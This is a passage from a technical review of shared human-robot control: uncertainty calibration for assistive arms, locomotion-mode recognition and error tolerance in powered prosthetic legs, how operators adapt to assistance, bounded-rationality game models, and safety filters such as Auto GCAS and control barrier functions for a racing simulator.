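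In both tests the expert could show the robot exactly what to do. The simulated expert supplied the correct action, and the person at the whiteboard moved the arm with a virtual-reality controller. Someone with only a two-axis joystick cannot demonstrate seven joint velocities and would need an easier way to correct the robot, such as choosing between replayed motions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) also deals with missing answers. Its algorithm approaches the target coverage without learning the true answer at every step, and it performs comparably to a method that always does.

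### Why an interval is wide

A wide interval can have several causes that call for different responses. If half the people in the training data grasped a cup by the lip and half by the handle, the arm should ask which grasp the user wants. If everyone used the same grasp but took a slightly different path through open space, the differences may not matter and asking would be a nuisance. Zhao and colleagues state that their flag cannot distinguish differing preferences from imprecise data. It also cannot distinguish either of these from a user whose joystick habits are missing from the training data.

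*CREDO* (2026) splits the width of a calibrated interval into two parts, one due to noise in the data and one due to a lack of data. This could help to identify the user with new habits, because the network has few examples of such inputs. It would probably not separate preferences from imprecision, since both appear as variation where data is plentiful. A predictor whose output can have several peaks, like those for the wheelchair, is better suited to this, because two preferred grasps would produce two narrow peaks, while imprecise movement would produce a single broad one.

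Yuan and colleagues distinguish the causes by calibrating a choice between actions instead of an interval. Their robot follows spoken or written instructions. It generates ten possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model judge which outcomes match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an additional option. Conformal prediction then uses the model's probabilities to form a set of plausible options. If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and learns from the correction.

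In two tasks on a real robot arm, people had to intervene for 5% to 6% of the steps with this method, compared with 16% to 26% with an ensemble. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers counted each question and answer as a single step. They also calibrated the system on 80 instructions and tested it on 40 more of the same kind, so the test did not include a new user with unfamiliar habits.

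The approach would be harder to apply to a joystick. An instruction such as "put the cup in a bin" leaves a few distinct options that the robot can describe, and the person can answer in a sentence. A joystick mapping has to interpret a new input many times a second, and the alternatives are often slightly different combinations of seven velocities. A robot arm could still use the approach at the few points where the choice is clear, such as between the lip and the handle of a cup, and rely on calibrated intervals for the rest of the motion.

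## A powered leg that misreads the next step

A powered artificial leg has to be ready for the next step about a second after the last one, so it can't stop and ask when it is unsure what its wearer wants, as a robot arm can. The wearer can't let go of the controls either, because they are standing on the leg and it responds to their own muscles and movements.

In an above-knee prosthesis, the wearer swings and places the leg with the hip while a motor drives the knee. Control is divided by joint instead of combined in a weighted sum of commands, as in arbitration on a robot arm, but the wearer and the motor still affect each other's joint. People with a passive artificial knee often pull back with the hip as the heel lands, which locks the knee straight and stops it buckling. *Design and clinical implementation of an open-source bionic leg* reports that participants kept this habit on a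 powered leg and overrode the knee's own motion, so it lacked the slight bend of a healthy knee in early stance.

### How the leg chooses a mode

Most powered legs have separate control modes for level walking, ramps and stairs. Within each mode, the motor typically makes the knee behave like a damped spring:

torque = −k · (θ − θ₀) − b · ω

Here θ is the knee angle, ω is the speed at which it changes, θ₀ is the spring's resting angle, k is its stiffness and b is its damping. Each mode has its own values of k, θ₀ and b for every phase of the stride. If the leg selects a mode whose spring is too soft while it carries the wearer's whole weight, the knee bends further than the wearer expects.

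Wearers can switch modes themselves with a key fob or a special body movement, but this is awkward. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* suggests that many commercial devices rely on manual switching for safety, because a wrong automatic choice can at worst cause a catastrophic loss of balance.

Research legs try to infer the mode. In *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and Huang (2017) used electrodes over seven thigh muscles and a sensor below the knee that measured the forces on the leg. Every 20 milliseconds, the system summarised the last 160 milliseconds of these signals and passed the summary to a classifier trained for the current phase of the stride. A majority vote then smoothed out brief mistakes. Hargrove, Young and colleagues (2015) found in seven patients that adding muscle signals, together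 with information on gait timing, reduced errors both within a mode and at changes of mode.

A camera can show the ground ahead before the wearer reaches it, but not what the wearer intends to do. Someone who walks up to a staircase, for example, may turn aside instead of climbing it.

The signals also change from day to day. Taking the leg off and putting it back on shifts the electrodes, sweat and temperature alter their contact with the skin, and muscle fatigue changes the strength and frequency of the signals. People who are new to a powered leg also change their gait as they learn to use it. Differences between wearers can be very large. *Lower limb prosthetic users' activity classification through real-world inertial sensing* (2026) describes a system that recognised eight kinds of terrain from one motion sensor on the prosthesis. Its accuracy on people who were not in the training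 data ranged from 22.4% to 71.7%. The system is meant to help clinicians prescribe legs, not to control them, but a powered leg with the same weakness could work well for one wearer and badly for another.

### Errors introduced on purpose

NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes an experiment by Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang on how recognition errors affect the wearer. Five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations walked on a powered knee that the researchers had programmed to make four types of error, which varied in duration and in when they occurred in the stride. The researchers measured each person's balance and asked how stable they felt.

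People did not notice some of the errors, particularly short ones and those that came when their weight was off the leg. Xsens, which made the lab's motion sensors, reports that in tests with two amputees, a 100-millisecond error at heel contact had no effect on the body's angular momentum, but a 300-millisecond error pitched the body forward.

The effect also depended on how much the error changed the mechanical work at the knee, which is the torque multiplied by the speed of rotation and added up over time:

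W = ∫ torque · ω dt

Zhang, Liu and Huang compared this work with and without the error. They used the results to define "critical errors", which they proposed as a new measure for evaluating recognition systems.

A leg can also switch to the right mode at the wrong moment. In *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) switched the mode at one of ten points, spread over two strides, as people walked onto or off a ramp. Five able-bodied men, who wore the leg on an adaptor fitted to a bent knee, and two amputees each made 120 transitions in a safety harness. All had trained on the leg for at least ten hours.

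Each type of transition had a window of about three to four phases in which a switch upset nobody's balance. For the able-bodied men, the window opened when the other foot landed ahead of the prosthetic one and lasted until the prosthetic foot touched the new surface, roughly half a stride later. Switches outside the window made people unsteady, although everyone completed every transition without stopping. Participants reported feeling every disturbance that pushed their angular momentum outside its normal range, and some that did not.

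The amount of extra or missing work that people could tolerate varied greatly between phases of the stride. In the two amputees, late switches from level walking to climbing the ramp reduced the work by up to 0.010 joules per kilogram of body weight while the prosthesis alone supported them, and by 0.122 while the knee bent during the swing. For a 70-kilogram wearer, these reductions are 0.7 and 8.5 joules. Only the smaller reduction was outside the range that people had tolerated in the team's earlier experiment.

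Zhang and colleagues did not test stairs because their prototype knee could not bend far enough for the wearer to climb them naturally. They expected mistimed switches to be more serious on stairs, since the wearer could trip.

### Why the error rate does not measure risk

These experiments show that two legs with the same error rate can differ greatly in how often they upset the wearer. The makeup of the test data can hide this difference. In *A Deep Learning Framework With Domain Generalization and Few-Shot Learning*, Anselmino, Simon and Hargrove (2025) used recordings from two models of powered leg. On the older model, level walking was the correct mode at 84% of heel strikes. A system that always chose level walking would therefore be 84% accurate at heel strike but wrong at every step on a ramp or down a staircase.

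Other errors have no effect on the wearer. Both legs in that study used the same spring settings for level walking and for walking up a ramp, so confusing the two didn't change the motion. When the researchers counted them as one mode, their calibrated system's heel-strike score on the newer leg rose from 87.6% to 92.4%. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* reports that confusing ramps with level ground is the most common mistake, so some published error rates probably make a system look more dangerous than it is.

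The opposite problem arises at changes of terrain, which are rare but hard to recognise. *A Survey of Teleceptive Sensing for Wearable Assistive Robotic Devices* describes a camera system tested on 12 people, with an error rate of 0.75% in steady walking and 6% at transitions. Suppose a wearer takes 2,000 steps a day on the prosthetic leg and 50 of them are transitions. At these rates, the system would be 99.1% accurate overall but would still make about 15 errors a day in steady walking and three at transitions, such as the top of a staircase. According to *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, transition errors are more likely to cause injury, while errors in steady walking are harder to anticipate and more frustrating.

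Accuracy does not reflect delay either. The camera system was more than half a second late in recognising 10% of the transitions it got right, and a delay that long could miss the safe window.

The harm from a misread step also depends on the machine. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* is about a device that adds torque at the hips of someone walking on their own legs. The device's flexible design makes the wearer less likely to fall when it selects the wrong mode, but repeated mistakes waste the wearer's energy.

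After a stumble, the leg's response has to fit what the wearer is trying to do. *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* (2026) tested a powered knee's responses with three people. The knee never buckled, but the participants failed to recover as often as they did with their usual passive legs. One of them often put her foot down before the knee had fully straightened, apparently because her way of recovering did not match the controller's.

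### Estimating uncertainty from camera images

Zhong, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Context Prediction for Lower Limb Prostheses With Uncertainty Quantification*, built a terrain predictor that also estimates how likely each prediction is to be right. Seven able-bodied people and one man with a below-knee amputation walked around a university campus with one camera on a pair of glasses and another on the shin. A neural network predicted whether the person was stepping on tile, brick, cement, grass, stairs up or stairs down, and which of these they would be stepping on one, two and four seconds later.

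The network makes each prediction 40 times, each time with a random selection of about a tenth of its units switched off. The average of the 40 outputs gives a probability for each terrain. Two measures of uncertainty follow from the outputs. One is H, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, without the normalisation used for beliefs about goals. The other is

I = H − (average entropy of the 40 separate outputs)

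Suppose the network is classifying an image as grass or brick. If all 40 outputs give each terrain a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69 and I is 0. Every output is equally uncertain, perhaps because the image is blurred. If 20 outputs give grass a probability of 1 and the other 20 give brick a probability of 1, H is still 0.69, but I is also 0.69. As with an ensemble, such disagreement usually indicates a lack of similar training data. A third measure is the network's own estimate of the noise in the image.

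Zhong and colleagues trained a second network to convert these three measures into the probability that a prediction is correct. They trained it on recordings not used to train the first network. The resulting probabilities matched the actual accuracy well, whereas those of an ordinary network tended to be too high.

The predictions themselves were about as accurate as an ordinary network's. With both cameras, the system correctly predicted the terrain one second ahead 95.2% of the time for able-bodied people it had not seen in training. It was correct 93.3% of the time for the amputee, although it had been trained only on able-bodied people. With the glasses camera alone, accuracy for him was only 89.0%. Amputees tend to look more at the ground near their feet, which may have reduced the accuracy of a network trained on able-bodied people's head movements.

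Zhong and colleagues suggest that a leg could alert the wearer or switch to a default "safe" mode when its prediction is uncertain. They tested neither response, and NC State's *Researchers Incorporate Computer Vision, Uncertainty Into AI for Robotic Prosthetics* (2020) confirms that the system had not yet run on a robotic leg. The study therefore gives no figures for how many decisions such a leg would withhold or delay, or how much more accurate its remaining decisions would be.

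A safe mode is also hard to define, because the leg must be in some mode when the foot lands. If it refuses to switch, it stays in the old mode, which may be the wrong one. A calibrated probability lets a designer compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose the leg estimates a probability p that the next step goes down a staircase, and using the walking mode on stairs would be four times as harmful as using the stair mode on level ground. Switching has the lower expected harm when

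1 − p < 4p, or p > 0.2

The leg should then switch even when stairs are fairly unlikely. If the network's probabilities were wrong, the leg would apply this rule at the wrong times. The factor of four would also have to be measured in experiments like those with deliberate errors.

The leg can also wait for better evidence, as long as it decides within the safe window. The system's uncertainty was high early in the swing and lowest in mid-stance, when the shin camera was relatively still and had a good view of the ground. For a ramp, mid-stance comes just before the window opens, so a leg could make its prediction then and still switch in time. Using only two mid-stance images per step cut computation by about 80% and lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points. A follow-up, *Efficient Environmental Context Prediction for Lower Limb Prostheses*, uses the uncertainty estimate to help choose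 the images.

Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard, blocking mode changes in any phase where they would upset the wearer's balance. This needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it cannot prevent a wrong change in the phases where changes are allowed.

### Adapting to new days and new wearers

Uncertainty can also be used to select which of a leg's decisions to train its classifier on. Liu and colleagues calculated the entropy of each decision over five modes. After every trial, they added the decisions with an entropy below 0.6 to the training data and retrained the classifier. One above-knee amputee did ten trials with this method and ten with a fixed classifier, without knowing which was in use. Halfway through, he took the socket off and put it back on, and the researchers warmed the room by four degrees.

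Both classifiers were right about 94% of the time in steady walking before the break, and less than 90% of the time after it. The adaptive classifier recovered to 94.3% within five trials, or about 25 minutes of data, while the fixed one declined to 82.4% by the last trial. The man reported feeling unsteady four times with the fixed classifier, three times on the way down stairs and once on the way down a ramp, and never with the adaptive one. Most of the fixed classifier's errors therefore did not make him feel unsteady.

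This experiment covered one person on one day. The method also relies on confident decisions being correct. If only two modes are plausible, a split of 72% to 28% is enough to fall below the entropy threshold. Any wrong decision below the threshold enters the training data with the wrong label.

Anselmino and colleagues used recordings from 11 above-knee amputees to test a way of adapting a powered leg to new wearers. They trained a network to recognise the mode while discouraging the use of features that identified the recording session. They then calibrated it with ten examples of steady level walking and five of every other kind of step or transition. A new wearer could provide these by walking a circuit of ramps and stairs five times.

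The researchers tested the networks on each session after training them on all the others. Four people supplied 24 sessions on the older leg, so the training data always included other sessions from the same wearer. Seven people supplied one session each on the newer leg, so every test was on a new wearer. The table compares the calibrated network with a basic one that had neither the special training nor the calibration. The scores are medians of a measure that combines how often the network was right when it chose a mode with how many of that mode's steps it found. Level walking and walking up a ramp count as one mode.

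| Leg and moment of decision | Wearer in the training data | Basic network | Calibrated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older leg, heel strike | Yes | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Older leg, toe-off | Yes | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| Newer leg, heel strike | No | Over 83% | 92.4% |
| Newer leg, toe-off | No | 93.4% | 94.4% |

Calibration helped new wearers most at heel strike. The overall difference at toe-off was not statistically significant, but the calibrated network recognised 98.3% of steps up stairs, compared with 88.9% for the basic network. Calibration on so few examples slightly reduced scores for wearers already in the training data.

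The calibration examples came from the same session as the test, so the results do not show how long a calibration would last. Because an experimenter switched the modes with a key fob during the recordings, the network's mistakes never affected a wearer. Anselmino and colleagues plan to test the system on a working leg next.

*Unified Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Enables Walking, Stairs, Transitions* (2025) describes one controller for walking, stairs and the transitions between them. Because the leg has no separate modes, it cannot select the wrong one, but it can still move in a way the wearer does not intend.

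## An operator who reacts to the robot's help

Engineers usually build intent predictors from the way people steer by themselves, and assume that people will steer the same way once the robot starts to help. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this assumption in two experiments and found it false in both.

In the first study, 24 people used arrow keys to pop moving bubbles with a ball that was too fast to control well. They played one round alone and another in which the robot supplied half of the command. In a further round, the robot moved the ball by itself, and key presses affected only the robot's estimate of which bubble the person wanted. The table shows how many people described each strategy.

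| Strategy | Steering alone | Robot supplies half | Robot supplies all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the ball actively | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at groups of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving as little input as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

People popped more bubbles when the robot helped more, so relying on the robot worked. But the predictor is built on the assumption that a person takes the shortest path to one bubble, and someone who aims at a group and leaves the rest to the robot doesn't do that. Random key presses give no information about the person's goal, yet the robot still updates its belief after each one.

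In the second experiment, thirty passers-by had to steer against the robot's help, trying to grab a cup of sweets while the arm pulled towards three false goals around the cups. With equal shares of control, they succeeded in 35% of their first 120 attempts. Everyone succeeded at least once in eight tries, and success rates rose slightly with practice. Some people found places where their push and the robot's pull balanced. If the robot pulls left at 5 centimetres a second and w is 0.5, the person has to push right at 5 centimetres a second to keep the hand still. A predictor built on unassisted steering would wrongly treat that push as evidence of a goal on the right. It would make the same mistake with the people who opposed the feeding arm's help.

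In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), Aronson and Short treat the assistance as part of the machine that the person has to learn to control. One problem they identify is that the robot's confidence in a goal can grow unchecked. In the two-cup example, it takes ten "right" inputs to cancel ten "left" inputs in a row, so a person who pushes hard against the robot early on may find it slow to respond later.

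People also rely on help without deciding to. *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011) studied 13 people who followed a target with an arm weakened by a stroke, helped by a robotic exoskeleton. The patients held up about half of the arm's weight and the robot held up the rest. When they also had to watch for symbols on the screen, their share fell to about a quarter and their vertical error doubled. The robot based its help on the tracking error, so it helped distracted patients as if they were weaker. Beeps that sped up as the error grew brought effort back almost to its earlier level.

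Other operators misjudge what the robot will do, or test the robot to find out. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), participants deliberately drove at the edge of safety when they had assistance, but were much more cautious without it. Recordings of their unassisted driving would therefore have underestimated the risks they took with assistance.

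Showing people what the robot plans to do can reduce misjudgements. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) reports that when people could see the goal the robot had inferred and the path it intended to take, they found its help more predictable and left more of the steering to it, but did not rate the system as more usable. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues conveyed the robot's intent through touch by varying how the robot responded to the person's input. This improved both performance and agreement between person and robot.

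A robot can also use people's willingness to adapt. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that estimates this willingness and guides the person towards a better strategy, sometimes against their preference. Teams performed better than when the robot always followed the person's preference, and trust in the robot stayed high.

### The joint task as a game

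Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, included the person's expectations about the robot in the robot's model of the person. They describe the joint task as a game between two players who want the same result. The machine's state x changes according to

rate of change of x = f(x) + g_h(x) · u_h + g_r(x) · u_r

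Here u_h is the person's input, u_r is the robot's, f describes how the machine moves by itself, and g_h and g_r describe the effect of each input. Both players try to minimize the same total cost, which adds up the distance from the target and each player's effort over time.

Two fully rational players would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour. This requires each to predict the other correctly. Models of bounded rationality drop that requirement because real people have limited information and time to think. This study uses a version called level-k reasoning, which builds up the person's expectations one step at a time.

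Suppose a cart is 12 centimetres from its target. The person moves it h centimetres and the robot moves it r centimetres, and the best moves minimise (12 − h − r)² + h² + r². Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best h for a given r is (12 − r)/2, and the best r for a given h is (12 − h)/2.

| Level | What the person expects of the robot | Person's move h | Robot's best response r |
|---|---|---|---|
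| 1 | It does nothing | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | It responds to a level-1 person | 4.50 | 3.75 |
| 3 | It responds to a level-2 person | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| 4 | It responds to a level-3 person | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| 5 | It responds to a level-4 person | 4.01 | 4.00 |

The moves approach the equilibrium, where both players contribute 4. A robot that assumed a fully rational partner would contribute 4 whatever the person did, even though 3 works better with a level-1 person.

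In the study, each level is a policy that gives an input for every state of the machine. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues trained these policies in simulation beforehand and stored five for the person, along with the robot's response to each.

### Estimating the level during the task

After every tenth of a second or less, the robot simulates the latest interval five times, with a different level's policy in place of the person each time. It then measures ρ_j, the gap between the real motion and the motion predicted for level j, added up over the interval. It does not need to measure the person's input. The estimate follows from two formulas:

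R_j(new) = λ · R_j(old) + ρ_j

p_j = exp(−β · R_j) / Σ exp(−β · R_k)

R_j is the accumulated error for level j, and p_j is the probability of that level. The designers fix β in advance, so here it does not measure model confidence as it did for the robot arm with an unknown task. The forgetting factor λ controls how quickly old evidence loses weight. At λ = 0.9, evidence from ten intervals ago counts about a third as much as new evidence. The tests used λ = 1, which keeps old evidence at full weight, so the robot is slow to detect a change in the operator's approach.

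An earlier controller for cars, in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), also assigned probabilities to a driver's possible levels, starting at 0.5 each for levels 1 and 2. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues' robot chooses its action using the probabilities of all five levels, so it never has to settle on one. It minimises the expected cost of the next interval plus an estimate of all later costs.

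With the cost functions in the study, the robot's best action depends only on the average input that the levels predict. If levels 1 and 2 are equally likely in the cart example, the person's average move is 5.25 and the robot contributes 3.375. It would contribute the same amount if it were certain of a 5.25 move, so uncertainty does not make it more cautious. Averaging is reasonable when the levels differ only in how hard the person pushes. If the levels predicted paths around opposite sides of an obstacle, averaging would cause the same problem as the wheelchair's average path.

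### Tests with simulated people

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues simulated all the people in their tests. In each interval, the simulated person picked a level at random from a fixed distribution and followed the stored policy for that level. One test used a standard nonlinear system from control theory. In the other, the person pushed the hand of a two-jointed arm while the robot drove the joints. The last two columns of the table give the KL divergence, which is zero when the estimated and true distributions are identical.

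| Machine and person's main level | True probability of that level | Estimated probability | Divergence at start | Divergence later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system, level 3 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.471 | 0.002 |
| Standard system, level 5 | 0.481 | 0.536 | 0.437 | 0.036 |
| Arm, level 3 | 0.829 | 0.361 | 0.946 | 0.476 |
| Arm, level 5 | 0.622 | 0.318 | 0.569 | 0.248 |

The later estimates come from 8 seconds into the task for the standard system and 60 seconds for the arm. On the arm, the robot gave the right level the highest probability but was far less certain of it than it should have been. These conditions favour the estimator because the simulated people used the same five policies that the robot was choosing between.

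The researchers compared their controller with two others that used the same estimates. One applied the stored response to the most likely level, and the other averaged the stored responses by probability. On the standard system, the new controller had a total cost of 112, compared with 188 and 155 for the other two. Most of the reduction came from the robot using less effort, while the simulated person worked 4% to 8% harder. On the arm, the costs in the same order were 11, about 978,000 and about 221,000. All three controllers completed both tasks, but the size of the gap on the arm suggests the stored responses suited it very badly.

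The results do not show that the improvement came from keeping all the levels, because the averaging controller kept them too. The new controller also calculates a fresh response instead of reusing stored ones. Each comparison used a single starting position, and neither included a controller that assumes a fully rational partner, which is the assumption the study was meant to relax. The new controller still relies on that assumption to estimate costs beyond the next interval.

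*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did compare its model with a rational one, using 41 real drivers in a simulator who had to take over from an automated car approaching roadworks. The model represents drivers' limits in perception and action, rather than levels of reasoning. These limits are errors in judging distance, a strong aversion to objects that approach quickly, and delayed reactions. The model re-estimates them from the last half-second of driving and predicts the next three seconds.

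In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the adaptive model gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% for a model of a rational driver and 22.0% for a constant-velocity model. The adaptive model gave at least two seconds' warning in 58.5% of cases, the rational model in none, and the constant-velocity model in 15.0%. Because every takeover ended in a collision, these figures don't measure false alarms.

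### When the person is not playing the game

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify behaviour outside the five stored policies. Some level will look likely even if all five fit badly, as happens when a goal is missing from the robot's list. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety monitor for cars that also estimates whether the other driver is behaving as the game-theoretic model predicts at all.

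The monitor computes an unsafe set of every situation where the other driver could cause a collision whatever the robot car does. If the monitor guards against everything the other car could physically do, this set is so large that the robot may never merge into a roundabout. The monitor can shrink the set by ruling out actions that a model of the driver makes very unlikely, but doing so is dangerous if the model is wrong.

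Tian and colleagues model the driver as either a follower, who responds to the robot's plan, or a leader, who expects the robot to respond. In both roles, the driver chooses a path according to the Boltzmann model, with rewards in place of costs. The robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate the role and β together, where β can be 0.1, 1 or 20. It then discards any path with a probability below 0.001 and guards against the full range of steering and acceleration in the remaining paths.

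Suppose a driver who is following can brake, hold speed or accelerate, with rewards of 0, −1 and −2 respectively. With β = 20, the probability of accelerating is far below 0.001, so the monitor ignores it. With β = 0.1, it is 0.30. Even assigning a 1% probability to β = 0.1 raises the overall probability of accelerating to 0.003, enough for the monitor to guard against it. If the driver keeps acting in ways that neither role explains, the belief shifts to low β and the monitor returns to guarding against nearly everything.

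The table gives the safety override rate, a measure of how often the monitor took control from the robot's planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full monitor | Roundabout, adaptive | Highway, full monitor | Highway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

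No collisions occurred under either monitor in any condition, but each condition had only 20 interactions, so a true collision rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. When the researchers removed the estimate of β, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout trials. When they kept the estimate but modelled the driver as ignoring the robot, the monitor stayed safe but took over about as often as the full monitor, even with a cooperative driver.

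Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human-driven cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive monitor's unsafe sets were much smaller than the full monitor's, and it flagged fewer interactions as unsafe, but these still included some that the human drivers had considered acceptable. Even an unsafe set calculated in hindsight from what the other driver actually did was more conservative than real drivers' behaviour. Like the replayed wheelchair drives, this test doesn't measure how a driver would have responded to the interventions.

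A robot car can fall back on guarding against everything people might do, but an arm that shares each movement with a person has no equivalent. Its nearest option is to give control back to the person, as the robot arm with an unknown task does when β is low.

### Real reasoning and longer use

Behaviour that fits a level well does not show that the person reasons at that level. In the cart example, someone who contributes 4.5 because of a tired arm looks the same as a level-2 thinker. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) cites an economics experiment in which people usually reasoned no further than level 2. Level 2 is the second of the five policies that Ascencio Trejo and colleagues stored, and levels 3 to 5 are almost identical in the cart example. In their studies, neither Ascencio Trejo and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues asked anyone what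 they expected the robot to do.

Sun and colleagues looked for independent evidence by tracking drivers' eyes. Periods when their model inferred unusually poor perception of distance usually coincided with unusual eye movements, with an average match rate above 75%. However, the model inferred no such problem during about half of the periods of unusual eye movement. The test was also lenient, because any overlap counted as a match and about a third of each recording counted as unusual on gaze spread alone.

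The tests of both game-based methods lasted seconds or minutes, which is too short for people to learn a new way of working with the robot or to lose skill through relying on it. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026) describes a robotic hand that closes by itself while the user moves the arm, and reports that people improve with experience and learn how to approach particular objects. A robot would therefore need to keep updating its model of a regular user.

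The evidence on relying too much on help comes from stroke rehabilitation. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, uses the term "slacking" for an automatic, slow fall in effort while movement errors are small. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* describes an analysis in which patients who slacked more recovered less movement. This correlation suggests that a robot that minimises effort in the current task could leave some users less able to do the next one. But it is only a correlation, and the patients were trying to regain an ability, so it does not establish that healthy operators lose skill.

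## A racing car that corrects the driver without guessing intent

Nearly all the systems described so far estimate a person's goal, path, habits or level of reasoning. Any of these estimates can be wrong, and people change their behaviour once the robot starts to help. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a racing simulator that makes no such estimate. It leaves the driver's steering and pedals alone unless a command is taking the car towards a collision or off the track. It works the same way whether the driver wants to overtake, set a fast lap or practise a corner.

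Safety filters of this kind already protect fighter pilots, even when a pilot is unconscious and has no intent to infer. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares an F-16's predicted flight path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up at 5 g and then hands back control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a tight turn and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before the system recovered the jet.

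Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Flying an undamaged jet into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

### Measuring how much room is left

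At high speed, the distance to an obstacle is a poor measure of safety because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes, an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 metres a second (180 kilometres an hour) towards a wall that it cannot steer around. Its brakes can slow it by 10 metres a second every second, so it needs 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres to stop. When the wall is 130 metres away, the car still looks safe, but perfect braking would stop it only 5 metres short. If the driver waits more than another tenth of a second to brake, the car will hit the wall.

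The safety value function measures the 5 metres instead of the 130. Let g(s) be the margin in state s, such as the distance to the edge of the track or the nearest car, with negative numbers for a failure. The value is the best achievable worst-case margin:

V(s) = max over all ways of driving on from s of (the smallest g that ever occurs)

If V is positive, some way of driving avoids failure. If it is negative, none does. A second function, Q, gives the same measure for a particular command a:

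Q(s, a) = min(g(s), V(s′))

Here s′ is the state that the command leads to. The safest command has the highest Q, and that highest Q equals V(s).

### Correcting early or at the last moment

A last-resort filter passes on the driver's commands while V is positive. When V reaches zero, a fallback policy takes over and drives to keep the worst-case margin as large as possible. If V is correct, this prevents every avoidable failure, but the driver feels no intervention until the car suddenly brakes or steers at full strength.

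Oh and colleagues wanted gentler corrections, so they used a control barrier function, which limits how fast the margin may shrink. A command is allowed only if

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − φ) · V(s)

where φ is a fixed fraction. With a margin of 10 and φ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 8, the one after that at least 6.4, and so on. Each step can remove only part of what is left, so the margin never reaches zero.

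The table shows how both filters act on the car heading for the wall. In every row, the car is travelling at 50 metres a second, the driver is coasting, and the filter acts ten times a second, so the car loses 5 metres of margin per step.

| Margin V (m) | Largest loss allowed with φ = 0.2 (m) | Braking by barrier filter | Braking by last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | None | None |
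| 25 | 5 | None | None |
| 20 | 4 | 20% of maximum | None |
| 10 | 2 | 60% | None |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | None |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A larger φ delays the first correction. Oh and colleagues required the car to keep 0.7 of its margin at each step, so φ was 0.3. In this example, braking would then start at about 17 metres instead of 25. At φ = 1, the filter would correct the driver only at the last moment. At φ = 0, the margin could never shrink, so the driver could hardly approach a corner.

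Intervening too early can interfere with what the person is trying to do. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", in that order. Fighter pilots have to fly low and close to other aircraft, so a system that eased the nose up well before any danger would get in their way.

### Finding the nearest allowed command

Ideally, the filter would choose the allowed command that differs least from the driver's. An allowed command always exists while V is positive, because the fallback policy's command has a Q equal to V. In practice, Oh and colleagues search only along the line between the driver's command and the fallback command:

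command = w × driver's command + (1 − w) × fallback command

The filter uses the largest w that satisfies the barrier condition. This is the usual blending formula, but here w depends on the danger rather than on the robot's confidence about a goal. The filter also checks the Q of the blended command. If Q is accurate, this prevents the problem seen with the arm and the jug, where two safe commands averaged into an unsafe one. The shortcut can still change the driver's command more than necessary. For example, if a little steering would be enough but the fallback command also brakes, the blended command will include some of that braking.

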